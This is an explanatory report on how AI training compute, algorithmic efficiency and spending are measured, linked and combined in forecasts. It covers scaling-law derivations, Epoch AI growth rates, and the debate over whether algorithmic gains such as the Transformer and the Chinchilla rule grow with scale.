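# How training compute, algorithmic progress and investment depend on one another in AI

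## What training compute, algorithmic efficiency and investment measure

Forecasters usually explain progress in artificial intelligence by a few measurable inputs: the computation used to train a model, the efficiency of the methods and data, and the money that developers spend. They commonly project progress by estimating a yearly growth rate for each input and then combining the rates. This works only if the inputs are distinct quantities. To get the odds of a sudden surge right, forecasters also need to know whether the inputs tend to surge together. Researchers disagree on both points, partly because they use different definitions.

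### Compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A modern AI chip in a real training run might sustain 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twenty times as many. It was the largest training run that Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, had on record in September 2026.

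The final training run, which produces the released model, uses a small part of a developer's compute. Experimental compute is the compute used for all other research runs, including small-scale trials, synthetic data generation and models that are never released. R&D compute is the sum of the two. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. It reports the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of actual operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

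### Scaling laws and algorithmic efficiency

A language model in training learns to predict text, and its loss is a number for how badly it predicts. Some loss would remain with unlimited compute, because nothing predicts text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss, and it falls roughly as a power of training compute. This regularity is a scaling law:

L − L₀ = k · C⁻ᵇ

Here L is the loss, L₀ the part that no amount of compute removes, C the training compute, k a constant and b the scaling exponent. If b is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss, L − L₀, by 11%, and halving that loss takes about a million times the compute. Because returns are this slow, researchers think in multiples of compute and plot it on logarithmic axes, where a power law becomes a straight line.

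Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If developers once needed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and now need 10²⁴, efficiency has quadrupled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Growth in algorithmic efficiency from any source is called software progress. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) argues that the older label, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer because much of the gain may come from better data.

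Researchers measure the benefit of a single change by its compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance by the same amount. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe how to estimate it for improvements that developers add after the main training run. Researchers measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without the improvement, then estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would have matched the better result. The CEG is C′ divided by C. For example, if a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 60 on a test, the improvement raises its score to 70, and the old method needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to score 70, the CEG is 5. Often nobody has trained the larger model needed for this comparison, and researchers can give only a lower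 bound. If the improved model beats a larger, unimproved one, the CEG is at least the larger model's training compute divided by the improved model's.

A measured gain in algorithmic efficiency always depends on the older method used for comparison (the reference algorithm). In 2022 work described in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a post on Ho's website, Erdil and Besiroglu found that changing the performance threshold could also change the time in which required compute halves by a factor of ten. The post adds that the gain can be measured as how much more compute the algorithms of 2020 would need to match those of 2024, or as how much less the algorithms of 2024 need to match those of 2020. The two answers agree when an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, but may differ otherwise.

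Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who triples training compute while efficiency quadruples has twelve times the effective compute, and could reach a level that would have taken twelve times the compute with the old methods. In the scaling law, effective compute simply takes the place of C. Write A for algorithmic efficiency relative to the reference algorithm, and take logarithms:

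log(L − L₀) = log k − b · (log C + log A)

Taking logarithms turns the product A × C into a sum. In base 10, the tripling contributes 0.48 and the quadrupling 0.60, for a total of 1.08, which corresponds to the same twelvefold increase. Forecasters who "add up" compute and algorithms are adding these logarithms. This assumes that a better algorithm doesn't change the exponent b. If it does, A varies with C, and the sum no longer has separate terms for algorithms and compute.

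*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" differently, to mean the research labour that AI systems can supply. This depends on inference compute, which runs finished models, rather than the compute used to train them.

### Spending, and how to count it once

"Investment" in AI may mean a funding round, a data-centre budget or a year of research costs. The part that bears directly on training compute is the money a developer spends to buy or rent chip time for training, and for that part an identity holds:

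training compute = spending on training compute × operations per dollar

Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars by calculating operations per dollar: the chip's peak speed, times the fraction of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation), times 3,600 seconds, divided by the hourly price. They assume a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for Nvidia's H800 chip. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Across the ranges they allow (15% to 35% utilisation in the main stage of training, $1.50 to $3 an hour), the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million. Code that keeps chips busier raises operations per dollar but not algorithmic efficiency, because the run still takes the same number of operations.

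The identity also applies to growth rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in training costs at 3.5× a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49× a year. Their product is 5.2×, close to the 5× a year that Epoch reports for training compute. The match is partly luck, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020, and the chip figure describes peak speeds and purchase prices rather than what training runs achieved.

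Investment should not be counted as a third factor alongside compute and algorithms, because growth in compute already includes its effect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that hardware improves by about 1.5× a year and investment in it grows by about 2.5×, which together give compute growth of roughly 4×. Better algorithms bring the growth in effective compute to about 10× a year, an estimate the paper calls conservative. Multiplying that 10× by the growth in investment would give 25×, but it would count the same spending twice. Training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

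Developers also pay for researchers and data, which the identity does not include. This spending improves performance mostly by raising algorithmic efficiency, so a forecaster who counts both software progress and the salaries behind it counts the same gain twice. Cunningham and colleagues break down the whole research budget in the same way. Growth in R&D spending equals growth in the prices of the inputs plus growth in their quantities, so a lab that doubles its budget while wages and chip rents rise has less than doubled its research effort.

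A company's total compute spending covers training runs, experiments and serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the annual growth in compute spending as 4× at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. These totals can grow at a different pace from spending on training runs, because a company can shift its chips between uses.

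### Current growth rates

Published estimates of how fast training compute is growing nearly agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives the same 5× a year as Epoch. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. Grok 4, from July 2025, was still the largest training run on Epoch's record in September 2026. Either developers have done larger runs without disclosing enough to estimate their compute, or compute for the largest runs has recently grown more slowly than the trend.

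Estimates of software progress vary widely, and they don't all measure the same thing. Much of the literature relies on a figure of about 3× a year, which Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In February 2026, Ho's best guess for all training, including the later stages, was 10× a year, though he warned that his answer might change from day to day. Scher (2025), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, expected 20× over the following year for "catch-up" progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Tadepalli pooled four estimates, one of which concerned the cost of running models, and got the equivalent of 2.5× a year.

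| Quantity | Growth per year | In powers of ten | Stated range | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 5× | 0.70 | 4× to 6× (90%) | since 2020 |
| Chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.36× to 1.66× (90%) | 2023 to 2025 |
| Software progress, all training (Ho) | 10× | 1.00 | 2× to 50× (80%) | guess of February 2026 |
| Software progress, catch-up (Scher) | 20× | 1.30 | 2× to 200× (80%) | year ahead, from 2025 |

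On a logarithmic scale, Ho's range for software is about eight times as wide as Epoch's for compute, and it is only an 80% range. If compute grows 5× a year, Ho's range implies that effective compute grows between 10× and 250× a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) reviews the literature and gives a range of 3× to 60× for software. Algorithms may therefore contribute about as much as compute, but the evidence also fits a contribution less than half or more than twice as large as compute's, measured in logarithms.

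### Jumps, and how series can be linked

A jump is a change in a series, over a stated period, that is far above the series' fitted trend. For example, Epoch AI fitted a trend of 49% growth a year to twelve quarters of sales data on chip performance per dollar. Actual growth was 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Purchases in 2024 delivered 23% more performance per dollar than those in 2023, and purchases in 2025 delivered 91% more than those in 2024. The 2025 level was therefore 28% higher than a year of trend growth from 2024 would have produced. But over both years together, performance per dollar grew about 2.35×, close to the 2.22× on trend. Whether 2025 counts as a jump depends on the length of the period and how far above trend the change must be, and an analyst has to choose both before looking at the data.

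A joint jump is a jump in two or more series within the same period. If two series each jump independently in one year out of ten, both will jump in the same year about once a century. Links between the series make joint jumps more or less frequent, depending on the kind of link.

The logarithms of any two quantities that grow at steady exponential rates are almost perfectly correlated, even if the quantities are unrelated. A high correlation between compute and efficiency from 2012 to 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the two are connected. Because a jump is a departure from trend, a shared trend that the analyst has fitted well does not make it more likely that both will jump at once.

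A change in one input may instead cause a change in another. More experimental compute lets researchers test more ideas, which raises algorithmic efficiency, and more revenue pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues draw these links as arrows and give each an elasticity, the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% rise in experimental compute speeds up algorithmic improvement by about 5%. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch, so a jump in spending may not raise training compute until a later period.

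The remaining possibility is that two series move together because of a common cause outside both. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× a year during 2023, and it has grown about 2.5× a year since. OpenAI's staff also grew about 2.3× a year, according to figures Tadepalli cites. The same rush of demand and money could have increased both chip sales and staff, even if neither caused the other.

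Compute and algorithmic progress can be correlated in past data either because compute drives algorithmic progress or because investment drives both, but a chip shortage would have different effects in each case. If compute drives algorithmic progress, a shortage slows that progress. If investment drives both, a shortage might leave algorithmic progress unchanged, or even speed it up, as developers spend on researchers the money they can't spend on hardware.

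## The view that the inputs can be counted separately

On the simplest view of AI progress, a better algorithm multiplies the value of training compute by the same factor in small training runs as in large ones. Forecasters who accept this view can revise the growth rate of one input without changing the other's. Most of the support for this view comes from two statistical studies led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI.

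### Algorithmic efficiency as a trend over time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, asked how much of the improvement in language models came from better algorithms and how much from scale. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. For 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the required data on publication date, size, amount of training data and how well the model predicted the test text. They then kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

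They started from a scaling law with one term for the size of the model and one for its data:

L = L₀ + p · N⁻ʳ + q · D⁻ˢ

As before, L is the loss and L₀ its irreducible part. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. To represent algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date:

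effective N = N · e^(g₁t)

effective D = D · e^(g₂t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g₁ and g₂ are growth rates estimated from the data. A later model therefore performs as if it had more parameters or training data than it does. The sum of g₁ and g₂ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Both factors depend on the date but not on training compute, so the equations assume that algorithmic progress and training compute are separate inputs. The study estimates how fast efficiency grew if that assumption holds.

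In the first version of the paper, the fitted constants imply that effective size grew about 6% a year and effective data about 2.5× a year. Together they give 2.6× a year, which halves the compute needed for a given loss every eight to nine months. Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, because the equation fits almost as well with one rate higher and the other lower. The data constrain their combined effect much better.

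Ho and colleagues estimated that required compute halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The final version kept the 8-month estimate but widened the interval to 2 to 22 months, even though it lowered the confidence level to 90%. This range corresponds to a yearly reduction of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. Their preferred equation gave a halving time of 6.1 months, and pooling many versions of the equation gave 7.5 months.

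At 7.5 months per halving, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of about 22,000 over nine years, the total Ho and colleagues give for 2014 to 2023. Their dataset goes back to 2012, but the earliest model whose training compute they knew dates from 2014. They estimate that the compute developers used grew about a millionfold over those years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in compute used accounts for 58% of that growth. The millionfold figure is a generous rounding, since the six-month doubling time they cite would give only about 260,000 over nine years, but the smaller number would still put the share at 56%.

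Ho and colleagues themselves call the 22,000× figure a naive extrapolation. They observed no gain of even 10,000× in their data, and could hardly have done so, because nobody in 2014 trained models large enough for the comparison. They also warn that some innovations may help only at certain scales. For example, they calculated that the Chinchilla scaling law, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for one the size of Google's much larger PaLM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses experiments to argue that much of the 22,000× depends on scale in this way.

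Still, the simple equation performs well. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version, with constant exponents and a steady trend in efficiency, explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out models' losses. Versions with other kinds of scaling exponent, including exponents that change over time, explained 88% to 91%. Constant exponents are therefore a reasonable choice because they are simpler, but the data don't rule out the alternatives. The estimated rate is also close to the one for image recognition, where Erdil and Besiroglu, using a similar method in 2022, found that the compute needed halved every 9 months.

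If efficiency depended heavily on compute, it might have grown faster once developers began scaling compute faster, around 2018 and 2019. Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of progress changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after each of these dates, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but noted that their test could have missed a smaller one.

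### From predicting text to general capability

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what a model can do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) instead used a capability score based on 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated capabilities and difficulties together. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best available score has risen by about 0.55 a year. The researchers used neither compute nor dates to estimate the scores, so the scores don't depend on an assumed relationship between compute and capability.

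To measure algorithmic progress, they then related the scores to training compute C:

capability = k · log C + b

The logarithm is natural. Here k is the capability a model gains from more compute, and b stands for the quality of its algorithms and data, so algorithmic progress raises b. Both are different from the constants in the scaling law.

They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a family share the same algorithms and data but differ in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. This is an important improvement on the 2024 study, because estimates from a mixed set of models can be biased. Developers have tended to introduce better algorithms and larger training runs together, and they choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

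The average k was 0.168. Using this value, Ho, Denain and colleagues calculated b for frontier models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k converts this rise into equivalent growth in compute of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. The result fits the other evidence fairly well. If capability rises by 0.55 a year and algorithms account for 0.30 of that, compute must account for the other 0.25, which would require it to grow about 4.5× a year. Measured growth in training compute is close to that, although the frontier trend and the estimate of b are based on slightly different sets of models.

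The estimate of 6× is very sensitive to k:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |

A lower k means compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. The bottom row has the opposite problem, because it fits one line through all the models. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the fit credits some of the algorithmic gain to compute. A more direct check looked for later models that matched an earlier capability with less compute. It put algorithmic progress between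 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×.

All of these estimates assume that k stays the same as algorithms improve. Suppose instead that an innovation changes k from k₁ to k₂ and b from b₁ to b₂. Setting the old method's capability equal to the new one's gives the compute-equivalent gain at training compute C:

log CEG = (b₂ − b₁)/k₁ + [(k₂ − k₁)/k₁] · log C

If k₂ equals k₁, the last term disappears and the gain is the same at every scale, as separate counting requires. If k₂ is 10% higher than k₁, the gain grows with compute and is 2.5 times as large at 10²⁵ FLOP as at 10²¹. A small change in k that is well within the spread of the LLaMA estimates would therefore change the gain substantially over the range of compute that developers have covered.

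Ho, Denain and colleagues say they didn't have enough data to test whether k changes. They would have needed frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute, so they could compare the gains at each level. They present their results assuming that gains don't depend on scale, and call this the most crucial shortcoming of their approach.

### What a share of progress means

Forecasters often use growth rates to calculate each input's share of progress. If training compute grows 4.1× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 4.1 × 3 = 12.3× a year. In base-10 logarithms, compute contributes 0.613 and efficiency 0.477 to a total of 1.090, so their shares are 56% and 44%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also gives 3× as the yearly rate at which models become cheaper to develop.

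The shares depend heavily on the estimates used. Epoch's 5× for compute and Ho's 2026 guess of 10× for software would give compute 41% and software 59%. The shares also depend on which quantity is being divided. In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues divided the fall in loss instead of the growth in effective compute. They used Shapley values, which credit each factor with the improvement it brings, averaged over every possible order of adding the factors. Scaling received 60% to 95% of the credit and algorithms 5% to 40%.

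Even when calculated carefully, such shares describe only past growth and can't be used to work out what would have happened if one input had stopped growing. The 56% and 44% shares, for example, are consistent with two different worlds. In one, efficiency improves 3× a year whatever happens to compute. If compute stopped growing there, effective compute would still grow 3× a year, and its logarithmic growth rate would fall by 56%. In the other, half of the efficiency growth happens only because compute is growing. If compute stopped growing there, the growth of effective compute would eventually slow to 1.7× a year, a 78% fall in the logarithmic rate.

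The same example provides the best argument for counting the inputs separately. While both trends continue, effective compute grows 12.3× a year in either world, so a forecaster can multiply the two rates and get the right answer without knowing how the inputs are linked. The method gives the wrong answer when one input departs from its trend and the other changes in response, as might happen in a chip shortage or a spending boom.

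### How forecasting models treat the inputs

Forecasting models differ in how far they treat compute and algorithms as independent. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, comes close to treating them as fully independent. It estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. As *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains, Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. Her six hypotheses about this came from comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation that goes into "training" a human brain. She then forecast when developers could afford that training, based on three factors that Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists as algorithmic progress, falling computation prices and willingness to spend.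 Each factor has its own trend, and effective compute combines them. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, also called the Full Takeoff Model, links the inputs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes it in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, which AI gradually takes over. The share of tasks that AI can do, the compute available for experiments and the compute available to run AI workers together determine how much research gets done, and research raises software efficiency. The two factors of effective compute are therefore linked, unlike in Cotra's report. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, has a similar structure but also includes the cost of expanding computing capacity quickly, so a sudden rise in investment doesn't turn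 into compute all at once.

Davidson's model and *GATE* both use a "semi-endogenous" growth equation, in which research produces progress but each further gain takes more research than the last. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a simple version in which experimental compute is the only research input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ is the strength of the link between them, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow at the same pace, which happens when

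growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

In this model, steady algorithmic progress requires steady growth in experimental compute. Suppose experimental and training compute both grow 4.1× a year while efficiency grows 3×, so that λ/β is 0.78. If the logarithmic growth rate of both kinds of compute halved, to about 2.0× a year, efficiency growth would eventually slow to 1.7× and effective compute would grow 3.5× a year. A forecaster who assumed that efficiency would still grow 3× a year would predict 6.1×. The gap would be smaller if researchers' labour could make up for some of the missing compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker leave this possibility out of their main model but consider it in an appendix.

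The AI Futures Project's model, from December 2025, includes labour as well as compute. In the model, AI speeds up coding and later takes over "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, but a limited supply of experimental compute increasingly holds back the gains from faster coding. Software supplies most of the progress in most of its simulations. But the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production, so better AI doesn't speed up the supply of chips. It also implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms.

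Simple trend projections and Cotra's report treat compute and algorithms as separate trends, whereas in Davidson's model, *GATE* and the AI Futures model, compute affects the pace of software progress.

Even a model that links the inputs can understate how often they surprise forecasters together. Modellers usually run many simulations, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as the growth of compute and the difficulty of finding new ideas. If they draw those values independently, ideas are no more likely to come easily in simulations where compute grows unexpectedly fast than in the others. Davidson's model originally predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040, but according to the AI Futures Project, both compute and algorithms then advanced faster than expected, and updating the model moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This one case is only weak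 evidence that the errors are connected, because two independent forecasts, each as likely to be too low as too high, would both be too low a quarter of the time.

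## The view that most algorithmic gains appear only at large scale

In Davidson's model and the AI Futures model, compute improves algorithms indirectly, through experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, argues that the link is more direct, because the most important new methods cut compute by a larger factor in large training runs than in small ones. If so, a developer who adopts such a method and then scales up will see measured efficiency rise for years without inventing anything else.

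The paper first appeared in November 2025 and was part of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. A revised version reaches the same conclusion, but its main total is about half as large.

The most important method in the argument is the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Before it, the usual network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries what it has read in a fixed-size memory. The Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier tokens. Nearly all large language models since 2017 have been Transformers.

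### Small experiments find small gains

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions that could explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They used ablations, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes. They trained a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the encoding of word order, the normalisation steps that keep the model's internal numbers in a workable range, and the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training.

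No single change gave a gain as large as 4×, and most gave less than 1.5×. The larger gains included about 2× each from Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of its updates to each parameter, and from better placement of the normalisation steps.

The gains also overlapped. In the revised version, the changes together gave only 7.9×, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* notes a similar gap in the first version, where the improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 should have given 3.5× but gave 1.3×. Multiplying the gains that different papers report for individual tricks will therefore overstate the total.

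Gundlach and colleagues relied on published estimates for innovations they didn't test: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3× for better data, and 1.6× for better tokenizers (which split text into tokens). The tokenizer figure may be too generous. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, traces it to a comparison with an unrealistic baseline, a tokenizer built only from English text and then used on many languages. Even with the 1.6× figure, the three gains multiply to less than 10×, and the total for small models stays below 100×.

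### The Transformer's advantage grows with compute

That left a gap of several hundredfold. To test whether scale could explain this gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million on web text. They tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, for at least four sizes of each design and used the trend to set the rate for the other sizes. Then they took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

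The Transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's as compute increased. In the November 2025 version, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. By contrast, the lines for a modern Transformer and a "retro" one without four later improvements were nearly parallel on a logarithmic plot, as were those for Transformers trained with Adam and with SGD, an older optimiser. Replacing the LSTM apparently changed the scaling exponent, while the later refinements mostly reduced the compute needed by the same factor at every scale in the experiment.

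A short derivation shows how a difference in exponents turns into a growing gain. Let the reducible loss be a₁ · C^(−α₁) for the old method and a₂ · C^(−α₂) for the new one, where a₁ and a₂ are constants and α₁ and α₂ are the scaling exponents. Suppose a developer trains the old method with compute C. The new method reaches the same loss with compute C′, where

a₂ · C′^(−α₂) = a₁ · C^(−α₁)

Solving for C′ gives

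C′ = (a₂/a₁)^(1/α₂) · C^(α₁/α₂)

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₂) · C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is a constant, as separate counting assumes. If α₂ is larger, the gain rises with compute without limit. If α₂ is smaller, the new method loses its advantage as compute grows and eventually becomes worse than the old one.

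In the revised paper's fits, the Transformer's exponent is about 1.39 times the LSTM's. The power of C in the formula is then about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The same gain can also be expressed in terms of the Transformer's compute, C′:

g(C′) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₁) · C′^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

The gain from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer grows with the Transformer's training compute raised to the power 0.39, or about 2.5× for each tenfold increase in compute. A formula based on the LSTM's compute has a different exponent but describes the same pair of curves. For example, a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP matches an LSTM trained with 7.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and an analyst can list this 26× gain under either number. Gundlach and colleagues use the newer model's compute for their totals, so 0.39 is the exponent to use when checking them.

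### A mistake that became more expensive

The other large gain that depends on scale came from correcting an error in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Under its rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that model size and data should grow about equally. The new rule is named after the paper's model, Chinchilla.

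Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann's equation for loss was right, put in the model size and data that Kaplan's rule would choose, and worked out how much less compute the better split would have needed. Their formula gives these gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× |
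| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× |

At around 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules choose almost the same model, so following Kaplan's rule wasted almost no compute. Above that level, Kaplan's rule chose models that were increasingly too large for their data. This may help explain why the mistake lasted two years. Developers had little to gain from correcting it until their training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

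The gain depends on scale even though it doesn't come from a new architecture with a better scaling exponent. At PaLM's scale, above 10²⁴ FLOP, it is much larger than the 4× that Ho and colleagues calculated.

### Reconstructing progress to 2023

To compare these results with the 22,000× estimate, Gundlach and colleagues calculated each gain at the compute of a leading model in 2023, which they took to be 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

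| Source of gain | November 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 725× | 352× |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Other innovations | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Scale-dependent share, in logarithms | 89% | 88% |

ICML's published abstract still gives the older total. The 2.6× for other innovations is about the product of the assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts and the measured 1.3× for refinements to the Transformer.

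Lowering the total from 6,930× to 3,360× barely affects the shares, because scale-dependent innovations dominate both totals. But it widens the gap with Ho and colleagues' figure from about 3× to 6.5×. The first version suggests that data selection, tokenizers or a long tail of smaller innovations could account for the difference.

Spread over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, 3,360× is 2.1× a year. Ho and colleagues' 22,000×, however, covers the nine years from 2014, and over nine years 3,360× would be 2.5× a year. That is not far below their 2.8×, so the reconstruction can explain most of the measured pace without a steady supply of new algorithms.

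The paper's "frontier" is also well below the largest training runs. Gundlach and colleagues took it from Epoch AI's trend for notable models, in which training compute grows 4.2× a year and reaches only about 10²³ FLOP by 2024 or 2025. Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much compute. With a gain exponent of 0.39, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would be nearly 30 times greater at Grok 4's scale than at 10²³ FLOP. Nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near that size, so this figure mostly reflects the formula rather than any real alternative to Grok 4.

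### How far the evidence stretches

The LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 total depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers this extrapolation one of the main reasons for doubt, since the difference in exponents might change with scale.

Two figures he quotes from the first version show how much depends on the slope. The Transformer's gain was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, both measured at the Transformer's compute. Between those points compute rises thirtyfold, so the gain exponent is

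log(26/6.3) / log(30) ≈ 0.42

From 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP is eight powers of ten. Continuing at the same slope gives

6.3 × 10^(8 × 0.417) ≈ 14,000

This is roughly consistent with the first version's total of 21,400× for 2025, which also includes about 2× for mixture-of-experts. Now suppose the exponent is 25% lower or higher, starting from the same gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP:

| Gain exponent | Gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain at 10²³ FLOP |
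|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (25% lower) | 27× | 230× | 2,000× |
| 0.42 | 43× | 760× | 14,000× |
| 0.52 (25% higher) | 69× | 2,500× | 93,000× |

The highest estimate of the gain is less than three times the lowest at 10¹⁷ FLOP, near the upper end of the data, but 46 times the lowest at 10²³ FLOP. Even readers of the same experiment can differ by this much. Forethought puts the gain at 28× at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, which implies an exponent of 0.32 and a gain of only about 2,500× at 10²³ FLOP.

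The revised paper's own sensitivity test also allows 25% either way, but it starts from 10¹⁶ FLOP and gives totals for 2023 from 485× to 35,860×. Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate of 22,000× falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that the rough agreement between the reconstruction and that estimate only weakly confirms either.

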